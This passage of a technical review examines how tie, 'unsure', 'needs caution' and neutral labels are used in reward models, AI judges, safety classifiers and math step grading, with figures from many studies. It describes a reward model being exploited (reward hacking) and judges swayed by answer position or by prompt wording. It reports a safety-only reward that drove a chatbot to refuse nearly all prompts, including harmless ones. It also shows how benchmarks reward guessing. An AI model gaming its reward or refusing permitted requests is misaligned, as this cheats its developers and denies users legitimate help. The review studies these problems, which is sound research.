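The choice between a fixed and a variable ν matters more for feedback labels. In the earlier example, nine lawyers prefer A and one prefers B. Ten people who know no tenancy law then press "tie" on the same pair.

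| Loss | Best margin, lawyers only | Best margin, with the ten ties |
|---|---|---|
| soft label of 0.5 | 2.20 | 0.85 |
| Rao–Kupper, ν = 3 | 3.19 | 1.03 |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 4.39 | 1.69 |
| Davidson, ν fitted to this pair | 2.20 | 2.20 |

With a fixed ν, the uninformed ties remove about 60 to 70% of the margin, and the tie-aware losses protect it no better than the soft label does. If ν can vary from pair to pair, the ties do not change the margin. In Davidson's formula the ratio of wins is e^d, where d is the margin, so nine wins to one always give a margin of log 9, and the ties only raise ν.

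That is the right result for people who knew nothing, but if ν varies freely, ties from lawyers who had studied both answers would also have no effect. The developer has to decide what a tie means before choosing the loss, and a single "tie" button does not record why someone chose it. With a separate "can't tell" button, a fixed ν would be safer for the remaining ties.

### Ties between good samples and ties between bad ones

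Two answers can tie because both are good or because both are bad, and a loss based only on the margin treats these ties alike. *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) argues that a developer should train on ties between good samples and leave out ties between bad ones.

Their reward model scores generated videos. Annotators see one video at a time and mark it "pass" or "fail" on a criterion, such as whether people's bodies look deformed. In a test with five annotators, they agreed 77% of the time on single videos and only 55% of the time when comparing two. The researchers then construct the training pairs from these verdicts:

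- A passing video and a failing one get a hard label for the passing video.
- Two passing videos get a soft label of 0.5.
- Two failing videos never form a pair.

The soft labels are meant to limit reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in the reward model instead of producing better outputs. Training only on pass–fail pairs does not limit how far apart two passing videos can score. The reward model may then give an extremely high score to videos with some superficial feature, and the video generator will learn to produce that feature. A soft label of 0.5 for two passing videos penalizes any gap between their scores, which discourages these extremes.

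Two answers should not be labeled a tie just because both fail a criterion, since one may fail it much worse than the other. In the tenant example, one answer gets a deadline wrong by a day, and another tells the tenant to break into the landlord's office and take the money. A tie would teach the reward model that these answers are equally bad, so a chatbot that often fails would get no credit for making a less serious mistake. Unlike a plain tie button, Arena's "both are bad" button makes it possible to distinguish pairs of failures from other ties.

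The results in *SoliReward* favour the soft labels, though not on the measure that developers usually check first:

| Training pairs | Reward model accuracy | Human fidelity of new videos | Motion quality of new videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass–fail only | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| pass–fail and pass–pass | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.330 |

Before this training, the generator scored 0.843 for human fidelity and −0.098 for motion quality. The reward model's accuracy hardly changed, but the videos improved noticeably. Both video scores are automatic, so asking people which videos they prefer would still be useful.

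Passing videos may also differ in quality. Lian and colleagues assume they are equivalent, but nobody compared them and declared a tie. Another of their experiments suggests that a developer can flatten the scores too much. They added a penalty that pushed the reward model towards a plain pass-or-fail classifier. Accuracy stayed at about 78%, but the average gap between passing and failing videos shrank from 3.72 to 2.97, and motion quality fell from 0.330 to 0.115. A soft label for two good samples is best understood as a decision about what the generator should stop trying to improve, rather than a record of what annotators saw.

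### One tie as two opposite labels

Some pairs look tied only because opposite strengths cancel out. *EditReward* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) deals with these pairs in a reward model for edited images. An expert scores each image from 1 to 4 on two criteria, how well it follows the instruction and how good it looks. If one image follows the instruction better and the other looks better, their overall scores may be equal. In this report's terms, that is a conflict between criteria.

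Wu and colleagues copy each such pair, label one copy "A is better" and label the other "B is better". They argue that the contradictory labels force the reward model to learn about trade-offs between the criteria. For a reward model with a single score, however, the combined loss is

loss = −log σ(d) − log σ(−d)

This is exactly twice the loss for a soft label of 0.5. At d = 2, the two copies have slopes of −0.12 and +0.88, which add up to 0.76, twice the soft label's slope of 0.38. Splitting the tie therefore has the same effect on a single-score model as giving the soft label double weight.

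EditReward's model predicts a separate average and spread for each criterion. But it merges the averages for the two criteria into one before calculating the loss, and neither copy of the pair records which criterion favoured which image. Two opposite labels are still equivalent to two soft labels of 0.5. The model can handle either kind of label by bringing the averages together or predicting a wider spread.

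A separate loss for each criterion would preserve the conflict. Suppose A follows the instruction better, B looks better, and the model starts with a margin of zero on both criteria. The merged loss has a slope of zero, so the model learns nothing from the pair. With separate losses, the slope is −0.5 for following the instruction and +0.5 for looks, so training moves both margins in the right direction. The dataset already contains the scores needed for this.

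The source of EditReward's reported gain is unclear. When Wu and colleagues split ties, scores rose from 62.2 to 64.0 on one benchmark of image edits and from 32.5 to 36.2 on another, but fell from 37.8 to 36.8 on their own benchmark. They increased the training data from 130,000 to 200,000 pairs at the same time, so the additional data may explain the improvement. They also report that splitting made the loss curve smoother, which could be the regularizing effect of any tie. A fair test would train on the same pairs three times, with the ties deleted, with double-weight soft labels, and with split labels. The soft-label and split-label runs should differ only by chance.

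### When the treatment of ties hardly matters

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) found little difference between deleting ties and giving them a soft label of 0.5. The paper uses preferences to train world models, which predict what will happen next in an environment such as a maze or a puzzle. Each label records which of two predicted steps is more realistic. A program with access to the true outcome assigned the labels, and it recorded a tie when both predictions were equally far from the truth.

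The researchers tested both treatments with two training methods in three environments. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, including ties lowered the error from 0.115 to 0.086 with one method and raised it from 0.078 to 0.085 with the other. Most differences were within the margin of error, and no pattern emerged.

Identical predictions may explain Bhamidipaty and colleagues' finding. In these environments, two predictions for the same situation may often be identical. The world model then gives both the same probability, so the margin is zero. At that margin, the loss for a soft label of 0.5 has zero slope, so including the pair has the same effect as deleting it. If this explanation is right, the finding would not carry over to answers that differ in wording, length and content.

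To check which case applies before choosing a loss, a developer can train a reward model without the tied pairs and then use it to score them. If nearly all the margins are close to zero, how ties are treated will make little difference. Chen and colleagues' translation model had margins with a standard deviation of 13 on tied pairs, so there was much to correct. Large margins on these pairs can mean that the reward model is overconfident, or that people pressed "tie" without being able to judge. Having experts judge a sample of the pairs would distinguish the two, and only overconfidence is a reason to train on the ties.

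## AI judges that verify and refute separately

An AI judge usually gives one verdict on a claim, such as "true" or "false". In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) instead use bilateral evaluation, which asks the judge separately whether it can verify the claim and whether it can refute it. Each pair of answers gives one of Belnap's four values, so a developer can get conflict and no-evidence labels from a model instead of from people. It is less clear whether those labels reflect actual conflict or an actual lack of evidence.

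### Two prompts and four values

The judge receives two prompts for each claim. It must end its answer to one with "VERIFIED" or "CANNOT VERIFY", and its answer to the other with "REFUTED" or "CANNOT REFUTE". It answers each prompt three times, and the majority answer counts. The claim's value is "true" if the judge can verify but not refute it, "false" if it can refute but not verify it, "both" if it can do both, and "neither" if it can do neither.

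Allen and colleagues illustrate the method with the claim "America was discovered in 1492":

1. Asked to verify the claim, the judge writes that it is accurate within the history of European exploration but leaves out the wider human discovery of the Americas. It concludes "CANNOT VERIFY".
2. Asked to refute the claim, the judge mentions indigenous peoples and Norse explorers, who came earlier, but sees no contradiction in the date from a European perspective. It concludes "CANNOT REFUTE".
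3. The value is therefore "neither".

Allen and colleagues interpret this as a gap in the model's knowledge, but the judge had the relevant facts, and its explanations contain evidence on both sides. In Belnap's logic, one report for a claim and one against it give "both". The two prompts set a higher standard, because a judge might call a claim verified or refuted only if the evidence is conclusive. Under that standard, balanced evidence gets the same label as no evidence, "neither". A developer who wants a label that means only "no evidence" should ask the judge whether there is any evidence for the claim and whether there is any against it.

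### Better verdicts on about half of the questions

Allen and colleagues tested the method on two benchmarks, using 400 question-and-answer pairs from each. GPQA contains graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and SimpleQA contains short factual questions on subjects from history to video games. Half the answers were correct. The judges were three large models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick) and three smaller ones (GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout). Each used three styles of prompt: a direct question, instructions to reason through a list of steps, and the same instructions with worked examples. As a baseline, the same models simply answered "TRUE" or "FALSE".

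The main measure was macro-F1. For "true" verdicts, F1 combines the share of those verdicts that are right with the share of correct answers that were judged true. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for "false" verdicts. A judge that called every answer true would be right half the time on this test but would have a macro-F1 of 0.33. Bilateral evaluation counted "both" and "neither" as abstentions and left them out of the score. Coverage is the share of items that remain.

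| Benchmark and judges | Macro-F1, bilateral | Coverage, bilateral | Macro-F1, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, large models | 0.699 | 59% | 0.633 |
| GPQA, smaller models | 0.608 | 50% | 0.559 |
| SimpleQA, large models | 0.736 | 58% | 0.657 |
| SimpleQA, smaller models | 0.624 | 50% | 0.570 |

On average, bilateral evaluation raised macro-F1 by 0.06 and lowered coverage by 0.46, since the baseline answered almost everything. It also used about twice as many tokens and took 2.6 to 3 times as long.

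Results varied widely between models. Across the 36 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, the change in macro-F1 ranged from −0.11 to +0.21. The largest gain came from GPT-4o with prompts that included worked examples. GPT-4o Mini scored below its baseline on GPQA with all three prompts, even though it could skip items. With the step-by-step prompt, 96% of its definite verdicts on GPQA were "false".

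These figures also come from tests that Allen and colleagues ran in May 2025, on six models that are now several generations behind. Current judges may contradict themselves less often, or in different cases.

### Would a confidence threshold do as well?

The baseline had to answer every item, and almost any method improves if it can skip the hardest ones. A fairer baseline would skip the same number of items, starting with those where the judge gives "TRUE" and "FALSE" nearly equal probability. Allen and colleagues did not run this comparison. They object that models' confidence scores are notoriously miscalibrated, but a threshold works with miscalibrated scores as long as right verdicts generally have higher confidence than wrong ones.

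How well a judge's confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones depends on how the developer measures it. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) compared several measures on three benchmarks of human preferences. For the judge Qwen2.5-7B, the probability of the verdict token separated right from wrong verdicts with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.73. When the same model stated its confidence as a number, the AUROC was 0.48 to 0.50, no better than guessing.

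The nearest evidence on factual claims comes from *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026). Here a judge decides whether a model's answer to a question is correct, and the method keeps only verdicts above a confidence threshold. The threshold is set so that at most 20% of the kept verdicts should be wrong. On TriviaQA, a benchmark of trivia questions, three judges kept about as many verdicts as bilateral evaluation did:

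| Judge | Model that wrote the answers | Accuracy on all items | Share of verdicts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | 68% | 47% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 71% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | 72% | 48% |

Skipping about half of the items therefore raised accuracy by at least 8 to 12 percentage points, with a single call to the judge. That is more than the 0.06 gain in macro-F1, although the measures, questions and models all differ. The threshold worked much less well where the judge knew little. On NQ-Open, a benchmark of questions that people typed into Google, Qwen3-8B was right 54% of the time and could keep only 7% of its verdicts at the same error limit.

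There is no evidence yet that bilateral evaluation chooses what to skip better than a confidence threshold would. Allen and colleagues have published their code and data, so a direct test would take little effort. It would give both methods the same number of tokens and drop the baseline's least confident verdicts until its coverage matches that of bilateral evaluation. Even if the two methods performed equally well, bilateral evaluation could distinguish conflicting evidence from missing evidence, which a confidence near 50% does not do. It would have this advantage only if its "both" and "neither" verdicts reflect the evidence.

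### How the prompt produces "both"

Overall, the judges gave "both" on about 30% of items and "neither" on 11% to 20%. Allen and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is more common than missing knowledge. Their detailed results show that this depends on the prompt. The table averages the six models:

| Prompt style | GPQA, both | GPQA, neither | SimpleQA, both | SimpleQA, neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
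| direct question | 11% | 14% | 8% | 29% |
| step by step | 49% | 2% | 44% | 11% |
| step by step, with examples | 40% | 3% | 31% | 12% |

With direct questions, "neither" is more common than "both" on each benchmark. Switching GPT-4o from the direct to the step-by-step prompt raised its share of "both" on SimpleQA from 6% to 56%. The prompts' wording probably explains much of this increase. The step-by-step refutation prompt instructs the judge to focus on "building an affirmative case for why the answer is incorrect", while the verification prompt states that the goal is "not to find fault". A model that follows both instructions will make a case for each side, regardless of its knowledge of the subject.

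Models also differ in how readily they agree with such prompts. With step-by-step prompts on SimpleQA, the two GPT models gave "both" 59% of the time and the two Claude models 20%. The Claude models gave "neither" on 30% of items, while the GPT models almost never did. SimpleQA questions have short, settled answers, so the evidence is very unlikely to conflict on 59% of them. The label seems to partly measure a model's tendency to agree with the prompt. That tendency varies by dataset, since on GPQA the gap in "both" labels narrowed to 53% against 48%.

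A developer can add claims whose correct value is known to measure how often a judge argues for a side only because it was asked to. A claim about an invented drug should get "neither", so a judge that returns "both" is making arguments without evidence. If the prompt includes two reliable documents that disagree about a claim, the value should be "both".

### Ninety-two contradictions about medicines

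Allen and colleagues also connected GPT-4o to a program that draws conclusions from a database about medicines. The database held 28 general rules and 200 facts about individual drugs. Some rules were deliberately false, such as "benzodiazepines are not addictive". The program applied the rules to the facts and derived 712 statements, including that Valium is not addictive. GPT-4o then evaluated each statement using six calls.

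This produced 92 contradictions, including 25 opioids that the rules classified as non-addictive and 11 beta-blockers that they classified as safe for people with asthma. Because the program uses a paraconsistent logic, it could still draw conclusions from the rest of the database.

The judge's answer about Valium was a plain "false", which was consistent in itself but contradicted the rule. An ordinary true-or-false judge with the same knowledge would also have caught the error. The example supports storing a rule and a judge's verdict as separate reports, but it is little evidence for asking the judge two questions. Because the researchers planted the errors, the 92 also can't be used to estimate how many false alarms the method would raise on a real database.

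"Neither" came up only twice, once for the statement that aspirin is safe for the heart. Allen and colleagues explain that low-dose aspirin protects the heart in some people and raises the risk of bleeding in others, which is again evidence on both sides.

### What a direct comparison recovers

Abstaining is wasteful if the judge could have given a good verdict. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) studied best-of-n selection, where a judge picks the best of several answers to one prompt. GPT-5 scored each answer on its own, from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied about two-thirds of the time.

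Landesberg then showed 7,000 pairs of answers side by side to GPT-5 and asked it to choose A, B or a tie. The share of ties fell from 60% to 4%. The direct comparison often detected real differences that the separate scores had missed. In 3,662 of the pairs, the separate scores had tied although the reference labels favoured one answer. The direct comparison was right on 78.5% of these pairs, with 66% accuracy where the reference labels were close and 94% where they were far apart.

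Such ties come largely from the scale. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three judges score 15,406 answers in five formats. On a scale from 0 to 100, the judges used at most 37 different values, mostly multiples of five. When they could only accept or reject an answer, the best score was tied for 77–78% of prompts. Equal scores therefore don't show that a judge found two answers equally good, and a developer should not store them as a tie.

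Landesberg's result strongly supports asking again before giving up, but it has limits. GPT-5 could still answer "tie", so this was not a strict forced choice, and the reference labels are imperfect scores. Judges also did worse at choosing the best of four answers when they compared every pair than when they scored each answer separately. The share of the possible improvement over random choice fell from 26% with separate scores to 12% with comparisons for GPT-4.1-mini, and from 80% to 69% for GPT-5, though these tests used only 100 and 40 prompts.

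The items that bilateral evaluation skips may contain less hidden information. If we treat macro-F1 as accuracy, the baseline was right on about 61% of all items, and bilateral evaluation was right on 67% of the 54% that it decided. If the baseline did equally well on those items, it was right on about 53% of the rest, barely better than chance. A developer can replace this rough estimate with a measured one by asking the judge for a plain "true" or "false" whenever the value is "both" or "neither", and storing that answer in a separate field.

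### Swapping the order of two answers

When AI judges compare two answers directly, they often favour one because of its position in the prompt. The usual remedy is to ask twice, reversing the order the second time. If the same answer wins both times, it counts as the winner. If the verdicts contradict each other, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording a tie.

This rule can create many ties. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that when the order was reversed, the verdict failed to reverse in 25% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for Qwen3-4B and 76% for Llama 3 8B. Giving judges a "tie" option does not solve the problem. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges with this option still gave inconsistent verdicts 31% of the time on average, and 24% at best.

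Gondara and colleagues use a simple model to separate preference from position. Each verdict v runs from −2 to 2, where 2 strongly favours the answer shown first. If q is the judge's preference for A and b is its bias towards the first position, then

v (A shown first) = q + b
v (B shown first) = −q + b

Half the difference between the two verdicts gives q, and half their sum gives b.

| A shown first | B shown first | Preference q | Bias b | What happened |
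|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | the judge found the answers equal |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | the judge chose whichever came first |
| 2 | −2 | 2 | 0 | the judge preferred A |

The usual rule records the top two rows as ties. In the middle row, the judge may have seen no evidence for either answer, so the contradiction there is not a conflict label.

Position bias differs between judges. Averaged over 500 comparisons, it was −0.33 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B, which favoured the second answer, and +0.89 for Nemotron 3 Nano, which favoured the first. When the researchers showed each judge the same answer twice, Qwen called it a tie 99.6% of the time and Nemotron 42%. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that 87% of Claude Haiku 4.5's 908 inconsistent verdicts on summaries favoured the second position in both orders, while one verdict favoured the first in both. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 142 inconsistent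 verdicts were split more evenly between the positions.

A contradiction is still weak evidence that the answers are close. In the model above, the verdicts contradict each other only if the judge's preference is smaller than its bias. With a bias of 0.33, the answers must be nearly equal in the judge's view, but with a bias of 0.89, one may be clearly better. The meaning of a tie recorded under this rule therefore depends on the judge's bias.

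When two verdicts contradict each other, *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) picks a winner at random, although its judge can also answer "no preference". Each answer gets half a win on average, as it would from a tie, but the random choice adds noise and doesn't record the contradiction. Storing the two original verdicts takes almost no space and lets a developer estimate the bias later.

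### Judges that may abstain

In *SCOPE*, Badshah and colleagues use both orders of a pair of answers to decide when a judge should abstain. They average the probability the judge gives to A across the two orders, and the judge abstains if the average is too close to 0.5. They choose the cut-off on pairs with known human preferences so that the share of wrong verdicts stays below a limit. With a limit of 10%, the actual share was between 9.7% and 9.9%, and the method accepted up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as simpler methods did.

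The average does not record why the judge abstained. A judge that gives probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 averages 0.5, as does one that gives 0.5 both times, but the first favors an answer for its position and the second is undecided. A developer should therefore also store the difference between the two probabilities. The tests left out every pair that people had called a tie, so they cannot show whether the judge abstains when the answers are equal.

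Another approach is to tell the judge in the prompt that it may abstain. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark of deliberately altered items for judges that handle images as well as text, let judges answer "N/A" if an item was unclear, nonsensical or impossible to assess. GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL did so on nearly half of one type of altered item, while LLaVA-Critic rarely did. When the models gave scores anyway, the scores were as unreliable as they were without this option, so it helps only if the judge recognizes that it cannot assess an item.

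Letting a judge look for evidence can reveal why it was unsure. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah and colleagues have an unsure judge search the web and try again. On NQ-Open, this raised from 7% to 82% the share of verdicts that Qwen3-8B could keep under the same 20% limit on errors. Much of its uncertainty evidently came from a lack of evidence. For 14% to 29% of items, however, the judge became less certain after the search, perhaps because the pages it found disagreed or didn't help. The system cannot distinguish these cases, because the researchers prompt the judge to use its "best judgment" when the results are inconclusive and don't record a reason when it abstains. Allen and colleagues suggest searching separately for evidence that verifies a claim and evidence that refutes it, which would record the difference, but they have not tested this.

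## Safety, reasoning and factual labels with a third value

Some oversight datasets already have a third value besides "safe" and "unsafe", or "correct" and "incorrect". This value often covers several different situations, and someone eventually has to count the items labeled with it as one of the other two. Some developers do this before training, others do it only when they score results, and a few leave it to whoever uses the data.

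### Raters who answer "unsure"

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains safety ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. For the smaller of its two sets, 123 people in the US each rated all 350 conversations. They answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations with "No" (safe), "Yes" (unsafe) or "Unsure". The dataset includes every rater's answer to every question.

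It also combines each rater's answers into one overall verdict per conversation. A single "Yes" makes the verdict unsafe. Without a "Yes", a single "Unsure" makes it unsure. The verdict is safe only if all 16 answers are "No". This rule is the "or" of four-valued logic, with "unsure" in place of "neither". After the researchers excluded 19 raters for careless work, just over 60% of the 36,400 verdicts were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. The 6% excludes cases where a rater answered "Unsure" to one question and "Yes" to another, so raters were unsure more often than that.

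"Unsure" does not record a reason, but the form also asks whether the conversation is comprehensible and whether the rater is familiar with its topic. A researcher could count the "unsure" answers from raters who didn't know the topic. Those answers would be close to a no-evidence label.

Keeping the individual answers also preserves disagreements that a vote would hide. A safety expert called 30% of the conversations unsafe although most raters had called them safe. Aroyo and colleagues offer the dataset for studying such ambiguity but do not prescribe how developers should score it.

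### "Needs caution" as safe or as unsafe

NVIDIA's Aegis dataset has a middle value that developers can count as safe or unsafe. For *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024), 12 annotators labelled about 26,500 prompts and conversations, with at least three annotations for each. They could choose "safe", one or more risk categories, or "needs caution", which was meant to let developers avoid blocking every doubtful request.

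Annotators were instructed to choose "needs caution" if they were not sure whether a text was toxic or did not have enough context to decide. In the policy that Ghosh and colleagues gave their models, the label also covers text that is immoral or toxic "in general". The label therefore combines annotator uncertainty, missing context and mild harm. It accounts for 3,461 of about 26,100 category labels (13%) and 148 of the 1,199 test items.

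Ghosh and colleagues then trained two versions of Llama Guard, Meta's guard model. They trained the defensive version to treat "needs caution" as unsafe and the permissive version to treat it as safe.

| Test set | F1, defensive | F1, permissive | AUPRC, defensive | AUPRC, permissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.941 | 0.941 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.844 | 0.847 |
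| ToxicChat | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.699 | 0.703 |

F1 depends on the threshold a model uses to separate safe from unsafe items. AUPRC measures how well its scores rank unsafe items above safe ones, regardless of the threshold. The two versions rank items almost equally well, so the choice of mapping mainly shifted the threshold. A developer could probably have got most of the same effect by adjusting the threshold of a single model.

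Part of the gap on the Aegis test set also comes from how the test is scored. According to *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (2024), evaluations on Aegis always count the ambiguous items as unsafe, so a model that followed the permissive mapping perfectly would miss 148 of the 787 items counted as unsafe and score 0.90. The permissive version did better on the two outside test sets.

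The meaning of "Needs caution" can change again in a product. NVIDIA's *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes a video generator that screens prompts with the defensive version because that version is stricter. The generator blocks prompts that fall into any of 11 listed categories and treats all others as safe. "Needs caution" is not on the list, so on that description a prompt with only this label would get through.

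NVIDIA has kept the "needs caution" category. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) defines it more narrowly, as a lack of context to determine safety. Several language models helped people judge 30,947 samples for the dataset's successor, *AEGIS2.0*. NVIDIA's *Model Overview* for the guard model trained on *AEGIS2.0* still lists "needs caution" alongside 23 unsafe categories.

### A "controversial" label without annotators

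The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a guard model with a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on which policy applies. Few items in the training data had this label, so the researchers generated more:

1. They split the training data into two halves.
2. On the first half, they trained a strict model and a loose one by changing the proportions of safe and unsafe examples.
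3. Both models labelled the second half. Where one said "safe" and the other "unsafe", the item became "controversial".
4. They repeated the procedure with the halves swapped.

This label marks items close to the line between safe and unsafe. Reasonable policies will conflict on some of them, but others may just be hard to classify. The procedure cannot distinguish these two kinds of item, because both models learned from the same kind of labels and neither represents an actual policy.

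A developer can count "controversial" as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). The table gives F1 scores, out of 100, for the 4-billion-parameter version on prompts:

| Test set | Trained with two labels | Three labels, strict | Three labels, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |

As with NVIDIA's two versions, the strict reading fits Aegis and the permissive one fits the other two test sets. The three sets evidently apply different policies, so no fixed two-way label could suit them all, which is a good reason to postpone the decision.

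But the report's headline averages overstate the advantage of three labels. They use whichever mode scored better on each test set, a choice developers can make only with labelled examples from their own application. The comparison also didn't allow the two-label model's threshold to be adjusted. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) objects to the two fixed modes for this reason and argues that developers should be able to adjust sensitivity continuously and by category.

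The mapping matters more when the guard model's verdicts become a training reward. In one experiment, the Qwen team rewarded a chatbot with 1 if Qwen3Guard labeled both its reasoning and its answer safe, and with 0 otherwise, so "controversial" counted the same as "unsafe". Another guard model classified 64.7% of the chatbot's answers as safe before training and 100% afterwards. The chatbot's refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, so if the refusal rate covers all of them, the chatbot must have refused at least 135 of the harmless ones.

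A second reward added a score for helpfulness and penalized refusals. With this reward, the refusal rate fell to 5.3%, and 98.1% of answers were judged safe. Because several things changed at once, the comparison does not show how many refusals came from counting "controversial" as unsafe. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic, now uses Qwen3Guard's three labels to evaluate other models, so the choice of whether to count "controversial" as unsafe arises there too.

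### Neutral steps in mathematical reasoning

OpenAI's PRM800K dataset includes a neutral label and leaves the decision about how to treat it until after training. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), people labelled each step of a language model's solutions to mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral. About 800,000 of these labels were used to train a process reward model, which scores every step of a solution.

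The paper defines "neutral" in two ways. In the main text, it indicates ambiguity, for example when a step is subtly misleading, or technically valid but a poor suggestion. In the labelling instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify but makes no progress towards the solution. An annotator who applied the second definition would be making a firm judgement, so the label would not record any doubt.

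Annotators also had no label for a calculation they could not easily check. The instructions required neutral and positive steps to be easy to verify, and annotators had to label all other steps negative, so a step that was hard to verify got the same label as a step with an error.

The reward model learned to predict all three labels, and the researchers merged them only when they calculated a score for the whole solution. They compared two ways of doing this, multiplying the scores of the steps or taking the lowest one. The table shows how often the reward model then picked a correct solution out of 1,860:

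| | Product of step scores | Lowest step score |
|---|---|---|
| neutral counts as positive | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| neutral counts as negative | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The largest difference was four of the 500 test problems, and which mapping did better depended on the scoring method. The third value did no visible harm here and made little difference. The paper reports that 73.1% of steps were labeled correct but gives no separate figure for neutral steps.

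Lightman and colleagues also dropped steps from training if the labeler could not complete the task. These steps are the closest the dataset has to no-evidence labels. Unlike the "can't tell" answers from 2017, they remain in the published data, which contains 1,085,590 labels before filtering.

Some later datasets kept a middle value. *VersaPRM* (2025) marks steps as GOOD, OK or BAD, where OK means that a step is correct but redundant, or makes only a little progress. This label keeps the firm verdict from OpenAI's labelling instructions but not the ambiguity. *VersaPRM* marks a step BAD if it would take extensive effort to verify, so unverified steps again count as errors.

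More recent work tends to use two values and keep any extra detail separate from the label. *BioPRM* (2026), which checks laboratory protocols, stores 1 for a correct step and 0 for an error, along with the type of error, such as a wrong object or parameter. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) also uses two classes and estimates uncertainty from the model's probabilities.

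*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a threshold instead of annotators. It labels the first step of a solution positive if the step's estimated chance of success is at least 0.5, so a step at 0.51 gets the same label as one at 1, while a step at 0.49 gets the opposite label. The researchers checked 450 of the automatic labels by hand and corrected 46.

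A third value would be most useful for steps that are hard to judge. *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains models that search for information before answering, used a stronger model to check a smaller model's labels. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.82 for final answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning steps, which were judged on whether they provided "new useful information". The paper attributes the low agreement on reasoning steps to the subjectivity of that criterion and notes that these steps made up only 10% of the sample. Still, agreement of 0.12 means that the labels for these steps are close to noise, and a two-valued record doesn't show this.

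### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Factual questions allow two kinds of abstention, which should be kept separate. A grader may be unable to judge an answer, or the model may decline to give one. Suppose the chatbot replies to the tenant, "That depends on the country. Where do you live?" The model has abstained, but the grader can be certain the reply is good and should mark it as correct. If the chatbot instead states a deadline and the grader doesn't know tenancy law, the grader should abstain.

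Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so they reward guessing over abstaining. A model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. If a wrong answer loses a point and "I don't know" still scores 0, guessing scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, and abstaining is better.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and says "I don't know" to the rest, while another gets the same 60 right and guesses on the other 40 with a 10% success rate. The second model ranks higher, scoring 64 to the first's 60, although it has made 36 false statements. Of the ten widely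 used benchmarks the paper examines, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, on which "I don't know" may score below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t). With probability p of being right, the expected score of an answer is

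p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t.

| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Expected score at p = 0.3 | Expected score at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

(The paper gives the cost at t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

Some school examinations already penalize errors in this way. The question must include the threshold because the right behaviour depends on it. A model that is 80% sure should answer at a threshold of 0.75 but abstain at 0.9. Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to adopt the rule, because a few specialized tests of honesty would do little to discourage guessing while most leaderboards reward it.

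Grading is only one cause of invented facts. Kalai and colleagues also show that a model trained to match the statistics of ordinary text will make some errors even if the text contains none. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to invent at least 20% of birthdays before any further training.

Preference labels can have the same effect as benchmarks. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that annotators often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, and that reward models inherit this preference. The AI judge in Zhang and colleagues' study had a similar bias, scoring an invented integral above an admission that the picture was unavailable.

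### A reward with three values

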